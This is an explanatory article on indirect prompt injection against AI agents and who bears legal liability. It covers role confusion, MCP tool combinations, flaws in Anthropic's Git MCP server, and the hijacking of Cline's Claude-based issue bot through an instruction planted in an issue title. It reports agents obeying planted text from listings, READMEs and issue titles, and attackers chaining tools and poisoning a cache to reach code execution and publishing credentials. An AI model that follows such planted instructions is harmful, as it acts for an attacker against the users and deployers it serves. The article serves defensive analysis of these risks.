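# Indirect prompt injection against AI agents, and who is liable for the harm

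## How text an agent reads becomes an instruction, and who may answer for the harm

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI system through the material it reads. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email, document or code repository, and an AI system working for somebody else later reads and follows them. The attack does the most damage when the system is an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is software, such as a file editor, browser or mail program, that lets the agent act outside the conversation. A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent may delete files, leak passwords or publish software in its owner's name.

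People who suffer such a loss will seek compensation, but the attacker is often anonymous or out of reach. That leaves those who trained the model, built a product around it, wrote the tools, or deployed the agent. Which of them should be liable depends largely on what failed.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. All of its input arrives in that one sequence, including the company's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and the web page it just fetched.

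Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A programmer using SQL, for example, can send a query to a database separately from the customer's data, and the database will then never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that language models have no such separation. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The model may follow that line because it only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

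Developers use special markers to divide the text a model reads into roles such as system, user and tool, and they train the model to rank those roles. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model Claude should behave, tells Claude to treat any instruction inside a document or a search result as information and not as a command. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between roles, its score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and it also became better at resisting instructions planted in tool output. But such training only makes a model more likely to follow the ranking and does not guarantee that it will. Rijo (2026) writes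 in *Explaining prompt injection* that "ranking is a preference, not a partition," and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers the best evidence so far of why the habit fails. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web prose in each of the role markers in turn, so the probes could learn only the trace each marker leaves. In a short conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The model's internal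 representation of the role depended on the style of the writing, and the markers made almost no difference.

The same thing happened with text that carried the tool marker, which is the case that matters for agents. When this text sounded like a user, it still registered as user text at between 79% and 88% in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. That is a correlation, but the team also tested for causation by rewording one type of attack text so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like the trusted role. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

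Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can give a guarantee. Suppose someone must guess from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and each is equally likely. The smallest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

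where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they coincide. The error is therefore zero only if there is no overlap at all. There plainly is some at the input, since the word "the" turns into the same list of numbers whether it comes from the employer or from a stranger. Untrusted text also feeds into the same internal computation that settles whether a tool runs, and training can cover only finitely many of the ways to encode a given message.

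The theorem is weaker than it first looks. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap persists deeper inside the model, where the representation of each word reflects its context. They show that a model's decisions about tools cannot always stay the same however an outsider encodes a given message. This is an odd test of safety, because a model that obeyed every planted order in every encoding would pass. The proof also does not measure how often attacks succeed. The list of designs to which the theorem does not apply is more useful, at least for a court. It includes separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the stream can influence which, and a policy program outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

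### Direct and indirect injection

The weakness is older than today's agents. According to Rijo, the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. At that stage people mostly thought of direct injection, in which an attacker types to the model himself to get around a content rule or read its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre defines it, the malicious instructions are inside content that someone asks the model to read.

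*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., February 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Once a model retrieves documents for its user, an outsider can control it without direct access by planting instructions in what it reads. An attacker can put an instruction where a search will find it, send it by email, trick users into pasting it in themselves, hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch the rest. Drawing on earlier catalogues of cyber threats, the paper grouped the harms into theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Willison (2023) called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

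Those products are now dated, but the classification has lasted. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) still start with web pages, emails, documents and tool output as the carriers, and add audio, messages from other agents and tool descriptions.

The difference between direct and indirect injection matters a great deal for liability. Someone who injects instructions directly is a user of the product, is bound by its terms, and often brings the harm on himself. In an indirect attack, the user has only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. The person who wrote the planted text may also have had the right to publish it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that a seller's permission to post content about a product does not give the seller authority to direct the buyer's agent.

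### From a listing to an action

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) illustrates the sequence with a harmless example about an apartment search. With a small extension, the example also covers tool use.

1. **Someone plants the content.** The owner of an apartment adds a line to the online listing, addressed to any AI assistant that reads it, saying in effect that this apartment has to come first whatever the client wants.
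2. **The agent reads it.** A user asks an agent for two bedrooms near work, under a set rent. The agent opens twenty listings, and the text of all twenty joins the user's request in the model's single stream.
3. **The model treats it as an order.** The owner's line gets the weight of a request from the user. The apartment goes to the top of the list although the rent is too high.
4. **A tool acts.** OpenAI's version ends with a poor recommendation. If the user has also connected a calendar and a mail account, the agent can book a viewing and write to the owner, passing on the user's name and telephone number.

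The calendar and the mail program carried out the agent's requests with permissions the user had given, and nobody broke into any system.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such an attack as needing both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Removing either one stops the attack. But an agent has to read outside text for tasks such as finding apartments, so in practice defenders tend to focus on the sink. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will succeed in deceiving the worker, so the employer caps the refunds.

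OpenAI and David C disagree about how much improving the models can reduce the risk. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, though it concedes that this will not always be feasible or affordable. David C regards models as "inherently confusable" and advises against using one at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. But both give much the same practical advice, which is to set tool limits that hold even after the model has been fooled. David C explains that when a model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

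### Where the tools come from

Until recently, a company that wanted its assistant to read a calendar had to write the connection itself. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes an open standard in which a developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI assistant, and the assistant connects to it as a client. Anyone can write a server that any compatible assistant can use.

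Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model finds and calls them based on its own reading of the situation. The same passage states that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can follow the specification and still let the model act with nobody watching.

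The Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote on its blog in March (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the combination rather than on any single server. A server that reads web pages is fairly safe alone, and so is one that sends mail. When a user installs both, instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent send mail, and neither server's author chose that combination.

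### A model that obeys a stranger, a tool that does too much

In the apartment example, the only failure was that the model followed instructions from the wrong person. Suppose the calendar tool also has a fault that lets it add entries to the calendar of anyone in the company, when it should write only to the user's own. That fault may go unnoticed for years as long as requests come from honest users. If the tool were sound, an attacker who planted an instruction would gain at most the powers the user already had, but the fault gives him powers that nobody meant the agent to have. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control system that programmers use, had flaws of this kind.

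The research literature does not always keep these apart. Li and colleagues separate indirect injection from "tool misuse", but they use that term for the agent's own mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan, such as sending a message to the wrong recipient. They classify each harm by its root cause rather than its surface appearance, which is also the right approach to questions of liability. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), by contrast, traces every surveyed attack on the layer where tools run to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". The principal is the person an agent works for, and the phrase suggests that somebody else has received the trust due to that person. The survey may miss other causes, because its search systematically excluded vendor advisories, the notices in which companies report holes in their own software,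 and that is where one would expect to read about faulty tools.

### The parties

At least seven parties can have a part in the chain.

| Party | What it does | In the apartment example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Plants the instruction | The apartment's owner |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The company whose model gave the owner's line the force of an order |
| Assistant maker | Builds the product in which the model runs, including its confirmation screens | The company that sells the search agent |
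| Tool author | Writes a tool the agent calls | Whoever wrote the calendar tool |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and chooses its tools, data and permissions | The user, or an employer who set the agent up for staff |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The person looking for an apartment |
| Injured third party | Suffers harm without having used the agent | A colleague whose calendar the faulty tool overwrote |

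One company or person may fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, makes the coding assistant Claude Code and has written MCP servers, so in some cases it is model developer, assistant maker and tool author at once. A programmer who sets up an agent on a laptop for private use is both deployer and user. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "operators", who build on Claude, from "users", who talk to it, based on their role in the conversation, and one person can be both.

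According to the same document, operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for ensuring that Claude is used appropriately on their platforms. An agreement like that may settle who pays between Anthropic and the operator. The colleague whose calendar was overwritten never signed it, so it does not bind them, and their claim depends on the general law.

### The legal vocabulary

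Most such claims would rest on product liability, negligence or both. The details differ between countries and between US states, but the core ideas are widely shared.

**Strict product liability** makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the producer was careful. The victim has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The usual justification is that the producer is best placed to make the product safer and can spread the cost of accidents through the price. This rule is hard to apply to agents. Courts and legislatures have had to consider whether software is a product, and when the model, the assistant and the tool come from three different firms, it is not obvious which firm made the defective product. A hobbyist who gives a tool away may not be liable under these rules, because they generally apply only to those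 who supply products as a business.

**The three kinds of defect** are manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect means that one item departs from its maker's own plans, like a bottle with a crack in it. This is rare in software because copies of a program are identical, though a corrupted release might qualify. A design defect means that the plans themselves are unreasonably dangerous, even if every item matches them. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A claimant could use the list from Pant and colleagues to argue that the maker should have put a policy check outside the model, and the maker could answer that the check would have severely limited the product. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a foreseeable risk or how to avoid it. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access it needs and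 to read each confirmation request carefully. Such advice helps a company defend against a claim that it failed to warn, but it helps much less where a cheap design change would have removed the danger.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. What counts as reasonable depends on the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, weighed against the burden of preventing it. Negligence can apply to people who sell nothing, including a deployer who gave an agent more access than the job required. A defendant will often reply that the real cause was the attacker's deliberate act. The outcome then depends largely on whether the attack was foreseeable, and a company will find it hard to argue that it was not, because researchers and government agencies have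 published warnings since 2023. A court could also treat the MCP specification's advice to let a human refuse tool calls as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires.

**Contributory fault** is carelessness by the injured party that helped to cause the loss. A defendant might raise it against a user who connected an entire mailbox just to search for an apartment, or who approved a message without reading it. Under the older American rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the claimant bars recovery. Comparative fault, now far more common, reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's fault, so a claimant who lost $10,000 and was 20% at fault recovers $8,000. Some states that use comparative fault still bar recovery if the claimant's share of the fault is too large.

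**Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect the full loss from any one of the parties who caused it, even if another cannot pay. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the tool author. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the tool author, who must then try to recover the other shares from the attacker and the deployer. Under several liability, the tool author owes only $20,000 and the deployer owes $30,000, and the victim will probably never collect the attacker's $50,000.

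## Anthropic's Git server: a flaw in the tool

Programmers use Git to track changes to the files in a folder, called a repository. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, mcp-server-git, lets an AI assistant search a repository's history, compare versions and save changes. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three vulnerabilities in the server. An attacker who fooled the model could use them to reach files that the deployer never meant the assistant to access.

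Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* traces the discovery to a new employee who read the server's code to learn how it worked. Cyata sells software for controlling AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to make them look dangerous. But Cyata's account is not the only evidence for the flaws, because Anthropic accepted the findings, the maintainers changed the code, and all three flaws have entries in the public CVE catalogue.

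### Three coding errors

The first flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was a missing check on where repositories could be created. Most of the server's tools worked only in existing repositories, but one tool could create a new repository in any folder the server could reach. According to the official entry, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), this opened those folders to the server's other Git operations. A folder of private keys that had been off limits could then become readable.

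CVE-2025-68145 was a failure to enforce a limit set by the deployer. A deployer could name one repository when starting the server, expecting the assistant to stay inside it. But the server never compared the location in a request with that setting, according to the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The assistant could therefore work on any other repository the server could reach. This was arguably worse than having no setting, since a careful deployer would have relied on it.

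In CVE-2025-68144, the server passed text from the model to Git's command line without filtering it. Git treats some text there as options that change what it does, so a value meant only to name a version of the files could make Git overwrite a file of the attacker's choosing. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the server now rejects any value that looks like an option and checks that the rest refer to something real in the repository. As in prompt injection, Git was treating data as an instruction, but a few lines of checking were enough to stop it.

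None of the three errors depended on AI, and an ordinary script that sent the same requests would have had the same results. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists the first two as path traversal, which means reaching files outside a permitted folder, and the third as argument injection. A model that was harder to fool would have made an attack less likely but would not have fixed the errors.

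### From a README to the victim's files

The Git server typically runs on a programmer's own computer, where a stranger cannot send it requests. The programmer's AI assistant can send it requests, and it also reads text written by strangers. Cyata's examples of such text are a README (the introductory file of a software project), an issue (a problem or request posted on a project's page) and a web page. If the assistant follows an instruction planted in one of these, it sends the Git server a request containing values the attacker chose. The server cannot check where those values came from. The attacker doesn't need a password or an account on the machine.

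The attack still works only if the model obeys the injected instructions. An assistant that asks its user to approve each tool call would also give the user a chance to stop it. Cyata showed how much damage an attacker could do after fooling a model, but published no attack success rate.

The flaws could load a private file into the model's context but did not directly send it to anyone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, so an attacker needed another way to get the file out. The software company Red Hat describes one such way in an attack on users of a different MCP server, for the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker posted an issue on a public project, and an assistant that read it copied private data into a public proposal for a code change. Red Hat attributes that attack to agents trusting outside content and to weak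 permission checks rather than to a classic bug in the server's code. Someone who connected both servers would have been exposed to the Git server's bugs and to the theft of data through the GitHub server.

### What a second tool added

An attacker could read and delete files with the Git server alone, but also needed a way to write files in order to run code. During routine operations, Git can run programs named in a repository's settings. The Git server could create a repository but had no general way to write those settings. Cyata's researchers combined it with a file-writing tool, which could write the settings but could not by itself make Git act on them, and got Git to run a program of their choosing.

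This greatly increased the harm an attacker could do. Code running under the user's account can usually do whatever the user can, including copying files to the attacker, so the limit on theft also no longer applies.

Baruch Weizman, Cyata's chief technology officer, said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) that tools which look safe in isolation can become dangerous once an attacker controls what the model reads. The article relays advice to judge an agent's permissions as a whole rather than tool by tool. The protocol's maintainers later made much the same point about servers combined in one session.

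That advice seems to put the responsibility on the deployer, who chooses the tools, but the facts here weaken that view. Anthropic itself offers a Filesystem MCP server for reading and writing files, and Model Context Protocol's README includes a sample configuration that sets it up alongside the Git server. The sample is meant to limit the Git server to a single repository, but it uses the same setting that older versions ignored. A deployer who copied it would have thought that both tools were confined.

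Other people never separately chose to add a file-writing tool, because code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf could already write files. Cyata says most setups had either this built-in ability or the Filesystem server, though some of these products have since tightened their restrictions. Where the ability was built in, the assistant maker supplied the second tool, and the deployer added only the Git server.

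A deployer would also have had trouble seeing the danger. Cyata's researchers are specialists, and even they found a way to run code only after their first idea failed and they had gone through Git's features one by one. An ordinary programmer could know that one tool handles Git and another writes files without realising that the two together could run a stranger's program. Anthropic was better placed to notice this, since it had written both servers.

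### Six months from report to repair

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. The report covered the ignored boundary and the unrestricted creation of repositories. The next day, Anthropic marked it "informative", a HackerOne label for useful information that does not call for an immediate fix. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report, which added the unfiltered arguments and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

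Anthropic's first reaction had some merit. At that stage Cyata had shown that an assistant could read too much, but not that it could destroy files or run programs, and Cyata went back to look for a more direct impact. However, the first report already showed that a security setting did nothing. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) records a similar failure in the Filesystem server, which could allow access to a folder outside the permitted one if the two folders' names began the same way. That advisory, rated "high", appeared on 1 July, six days after Anthropic set aside the report on the Git server.

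The first fix came in version 2025.9.25, released on 25 September. It removed the tool for creating repositories, since the server was only supposed to work with existing ones. An outside contributor with the username 0dd wrote it, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) acknowledges. The change, *Merge pull request #2757 from 0dd/security/git-server-optimization*, touched two files, adding 6 lines and deleting 29. A US claimant who needs to show a reasonable alternative design could cite this change and how little work it required.

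The other two flaws took longer to fix. According to the release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git*, a new version came out on 25 November, 11 weeks after Anthropic had accepted the report, and it still contained both. The maintainers committed the repair on 17 December and released it as version 2025.12.18 the next day, 177 days after the first report. The new checks were again routine. To enforce the boundary, the server follows any shortcuts to find the requested folder's true location and confirms that it lies within the permitted folder.

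The maintainers may have had notice even earlier. GitHub user sparesparrow proposed a fix, *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access*, for a public complaint that the server ignored its repository setting. GitHub numbers complaints and proposed changes in the order people file them. The complaint was number 604 and the proposal number 630, so both came long before number 2757, the change that removed the repository tool in September. A court would want the exact dates, because if they fall before 24 June, the maintainers had public notice of the ignored boundary before Cyata wrote to Anthropic.

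### Why the severity scores differ

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual measure of a software flaw's severity and runs from 0 to 10. GitHub and GitLab, another code-hosting company, rated the same flaws quite differently.

| Flaw | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | GitLab, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted creation of repositories (CVE-2025-68143) | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high |
| Unfiltered arguments (CVE-2025-68144) | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high |
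| Ignored boundary (CVE-2025-68145) | 6.4, medium | 8.1, high |

The Hacker News appears to have swapped the scores of the last two. Cyata attributes the gap to GitHub's move to the newer, more finely divided version of the scoring system. That explanation is correct but incomplete. Version 4.0 separates harm to the faulty program from harm to other systems around it. GitHub recorded no harm to the Git server and put all of it under other systems, where harm counts for less in the final score. GitLab, using version 3.1, counted the harm in full.

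The choice of CVSS version cannot fully explain the difference in scores, because the US standards agency NIST also used version 3.1 and scored the ignored boundary 9.1, or "critical". GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives it 8.1. The two assessments differ only because GitLab assumed that the user has to do something for the attack to work, and NIST assumed that the user does not. GitHub's assessment rates the user's part as "passive", which in CVSS 4.0 covers ordinary actions by someone who does not know that they will set off an attack. That seems the best description of a person who asks an assistant to summarise a web page.

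Lawyers for each side will be able to cite a score that supports their case. The scores don't measure how likely an attack is, and a user could lose every file to a flaw that GitHub's table rates "medium".

### No known victim

There is no public evidence that anyone has used these flaws to cause harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "Exploitation: none" for the ignored-boundary flaw on 18 December 2025, and GCVE still showed that entry in October 2026. WatchStack's *model_context_protocol_servers*, a summary of vulnerability data, counts eight flaws in this family of servers and reports that none are on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

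This evidence is fairly weak because CISA made its entry the day after the flaws became public and a month before Cyata explained how an attack would work. A planted request to the server would also have looked much like a genuine one, and many private users probably keep no log of their assistant's requests. A statistical forecast that GCVE reproduces put the chance of exploitation at about 7% in October 2026, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws, but it doesn't show that an attack took place.

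An automated monitor of AI news run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, went further and classed the case as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard. The AI-generated explanation in *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution* states that the harm was "realized or imminent" because researchers had confirmed the flaws and the maintainers had fixed them. But confirming a flaw shows only that harm was possible, and the entry identifies nobody who lost anything. A claimant would have to prove an actual loss and trace it to one of these flaws.

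### An example that people installed

A claimant would also have to work out whom to sue. Anthropic's *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* (2026), the public listing for a later release, names Anthropic as the author. But the README says that a steering group maintains the servers, and describes the project as "Managed by Anthropic, but built together with the community". The US vulnerability database lists the vendor as "lfprojects", a name associated with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The best evidence for the period when the flaws were in the code may be an older version of Anthropic's *Security Policy* for the project. It stated that Anthropic maintained the reference servers, and it invited researchers to report vulnerabilities in them.

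A reference implementation is a working example that shows other programmers how to use a standard. Anthropic could argue that nobody should have relied on one for real work. The README now says that the servers are meant as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and the Git server's listing says it is in early development. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which appears to be the later version, repeats the warning and says that the project no longer accepts vulnerability reports about these servers.

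The argument has some force, but the same README also presents the servers as a way to give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources", and gives installation instructions. The older text in Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol servers* has no warning between the introduction and that promise. Anthropic would therefore need to show that the warning was there when the claimant installed the server. People certainly did install it, since Ecosyste.ms' *mcp-server-git* recorded 48,792 downloads in one month in autumn 2025. The number of users is unknown because automated systems often download the same package many times.

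The flaws may also have been more harmful because the server was an example. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called it the server that "developers are expected to copy". If a programmer had copied the faulty code into a new product, an update to Anthropic's version would not fix that product.

A defendant will ask people who ran the original why they did not update. The answer depends on the date and must also account for a fourth flaw, which GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* describes. The tool that marks files to be saved also accepted files from outside the repository.

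| Version | Released | Flaws still present |
|---|---|---|
| 2025.7.1 | 1 July 2025 | All four |
| 2025.9.25 | 25 September 2025 | Unfiltered arguments, ignored boundary, outside files |
| 2025.11.25 | 25 November 2025 | Unfiltered arguments, ignored boundary, outside files |
| 2025.12.18 | 18 December 2025 | Outside files |
| 2026.1.14 | 14 January 2026 | None of the four |

Before 18 December, even a user who installed every update immediately had at least three of the flaws, and the only complete protection was to stop using the server. Users also had little reason to install the September version quickly. It removed the dangerous repository tool, but the CVE entry explaining why did not appear until 17 December, almost three months later. Until then, only someone who followed changes to the code would have known that it was a security fix.

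The case against users who did not update becomes much stronger from late December, and EU law has specific rules on both missed updates and free software. But users still needed to know which version to install. Cyata's January 2026 article recommended version 2025.12.18 "or later". A reader who installed exactly that version would have fixed the three flaws Cyata had found but not the fourth, even though a fix for it was already available.

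## Cline's issue-sorting bot: permissions set by the deployer

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with five million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025 they added a bot to its public GitHub repository. The bot used Anthropic's Claude to read and answer every issue that anyone posted there, and it could also run commands. About eight weeks later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, and that version installed a second AI agent on users' computers.

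No bug in the bot's tools is known to have contributed to the attack, unlike in the case of Anthropic's Git server. The tools did what Cline had enabled them to do, but for anyone with a GitHub account. Although Cline makes an assistant itself, it was the deployer here. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the company among both the alleged deployers and those harmed.

### How the bot led to the publishing credentials

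The bot ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a prepared job on a temporary computer whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue. It used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude inside such a job. Normally only people with permission to change a repository can trigger Claude Code Action, but Cline turned on a setting that let anyone do so. The job copied the title of each new issue directly into Claude's instructions.

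The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). He planted an instruction in the title of an issue on his own copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt, though he doesn't give the number of attempts. The instruction made Claude run an outside program that it could not inspect first.

The bot could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key that gave it access to Claude. But it shared a cache with other jobs, which stored files there to avoid downloading them again. One of those jobs built a test release of Cline every night, and it held the credentials for publishing Cline while it took files from the cache. Someone who controlled the bot could therefore leave altered files in the cache, and these could expose the credentials when the nightly job used them.

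Cline's credentials for test releases could also publish ordinary releases. Two of the marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie each credential to a publisher, so it covers everything that publisher offers. The public registry npm, which distributes the command-line program, ties each credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases. Khan recommended that Cline remove the bot's ability to run commands, keep the cache out of release jobs, and publish test versions under a separate identity. Any one of these changes would have protected the ordinary releases from this attack.

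### From a private report to an unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel for security reports and by email. He tried to reach a Cline developer on 8 January, the chief executive on 18 January and the company's security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026).

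The company then began replacing the credentials that the bot might have exposed. It deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. The mistake was easy to miss because npm's management page for the organisation showed no active credentials. On 10 February somebody wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything and that users did not need to act. It later told Khan that it should have looked into his warning "more carefully rather than treating our rotation as complete".

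At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline had told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but the credential let its holder skip that step by publishing directly to npm. Cline's advisory in OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes the only change as an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as obsolete seven minutes later, after it had been up for about eight hours.

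The security company StepSecurity had noticed the release within 14 minutes. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier versions carried cryptographic proof that they came from Cline's automated release process, but this one did not. Cline had therefore adopted a safer way to publish without disabling the old one. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs advises maintainers to disable the older kind of publishing credential (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), and Cline has since done so.

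### Was the bot the way in?

Khan called the bot "the most obvious path" to the credential but could not confirm that the thief had used it. He had seen odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, and they looked like the traces of a cache-tampering tool he had published. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) also notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential.

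In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), Michael Bargury describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on Cline's repository on 28 January, 27 days after Khan's private report, with an instruction in the title that closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a public copy of the repository. Bargury concludes with "high confidence" that the account's owner found the copy, stole the credentials and later published the release.

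The archive is good evidence that somebody attacked the bot that day, but the later steps rest more on inference. Bargury could not recover the program the attacker wanted Claude to run, and he shows no direct link between the account and the npm release three weeks later. However, the odd failures in the release job began three days after the attack, and Cline itself gave the bot as the explanation in its post-mortem. A civil court usually has to decide only what is more likely than not, and on this evidence it would probably find that the thief got in through the bot.

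Bargury also suspects that the thief was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had just been testing a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters, and the program installed through Cline was not malware.

### What the figure of 4,000 counts

The figure of 4,000 victims, often given in reports of the incident, comes from Likhith, who wrote that the version "was downloaded approximately 4,000 times". By March, LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) was giving the figure as 4,000 installations in its text and 4,000 machines in its title, relaying another site's report.

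As with the Git server, downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. The security company Socket, quoted in the AI Incident Database, put the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. That is about 4,300 every eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly what Cline would normally record in that time. The figure could include many machines that built software automatically and then shut down. Microsoft's security staff saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News reported, but gave no number.

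Security companies also disagreed about the danger to those who did install it. Likhith called OpenClaw a persistent foothold for an attacker, since it can run in the background with wide access to the machine. Plate rated the impact low because the installation did not set up or start that background service. Likhith also cited a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions before late January, and the release fetched the latest one. Cline reported that nobody had accessed user data. Most users probably lost only the time they spent checking their computers and removing the program, but the thief could just as easily have sent them one that stole passwords.

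### What each party contributed

The incident needed mistakes or choices by several parties, and most of them have some answer to a claim.

| Party | Contribution | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as model developer | Trained a model that obeyed an instruction in an issue title | No developer can yet guarantee that a model will refuse |
| Anthropic, as author of Claude Code Action | Offered a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent | The setting was off by default, and the documentation called it risky |
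| Cline, as deployer | Let an agent that could run commands read strangers' text; left a report unanswered for 39 days; deleted the wrong credential | It removed the bot quickly after publication, and npm's page did not show the live credential |
| GitHub | Let the bot and the release job share a cache; changed its rules for clearing old files in November 2025, which Khan says made tampering much easier | Cline could have kept its release job away from the cache |
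| npm | Showed no active credentials on the page that Cline checked | Cline could have tested whether the old credential still worked |
| Khan | Tested the attack on a copy that the public could see | He reported the flaw privately and never tested it on Cline's own repository |
| The thief | Stole the credential and published the release | None, though the choice of a harmless program limited the damage |

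Anthropic's best defence is that it warned users about the open setting. By 20 November 2025, a month before Cline launched the bot, Anthropic had labelled the setting "RISKY" in the software's documentation (*Security*, 2025). It called the setting "a significant security risk" and said people should use it only for jobs with "extremely limited permissions", such as one that can only write to issues.

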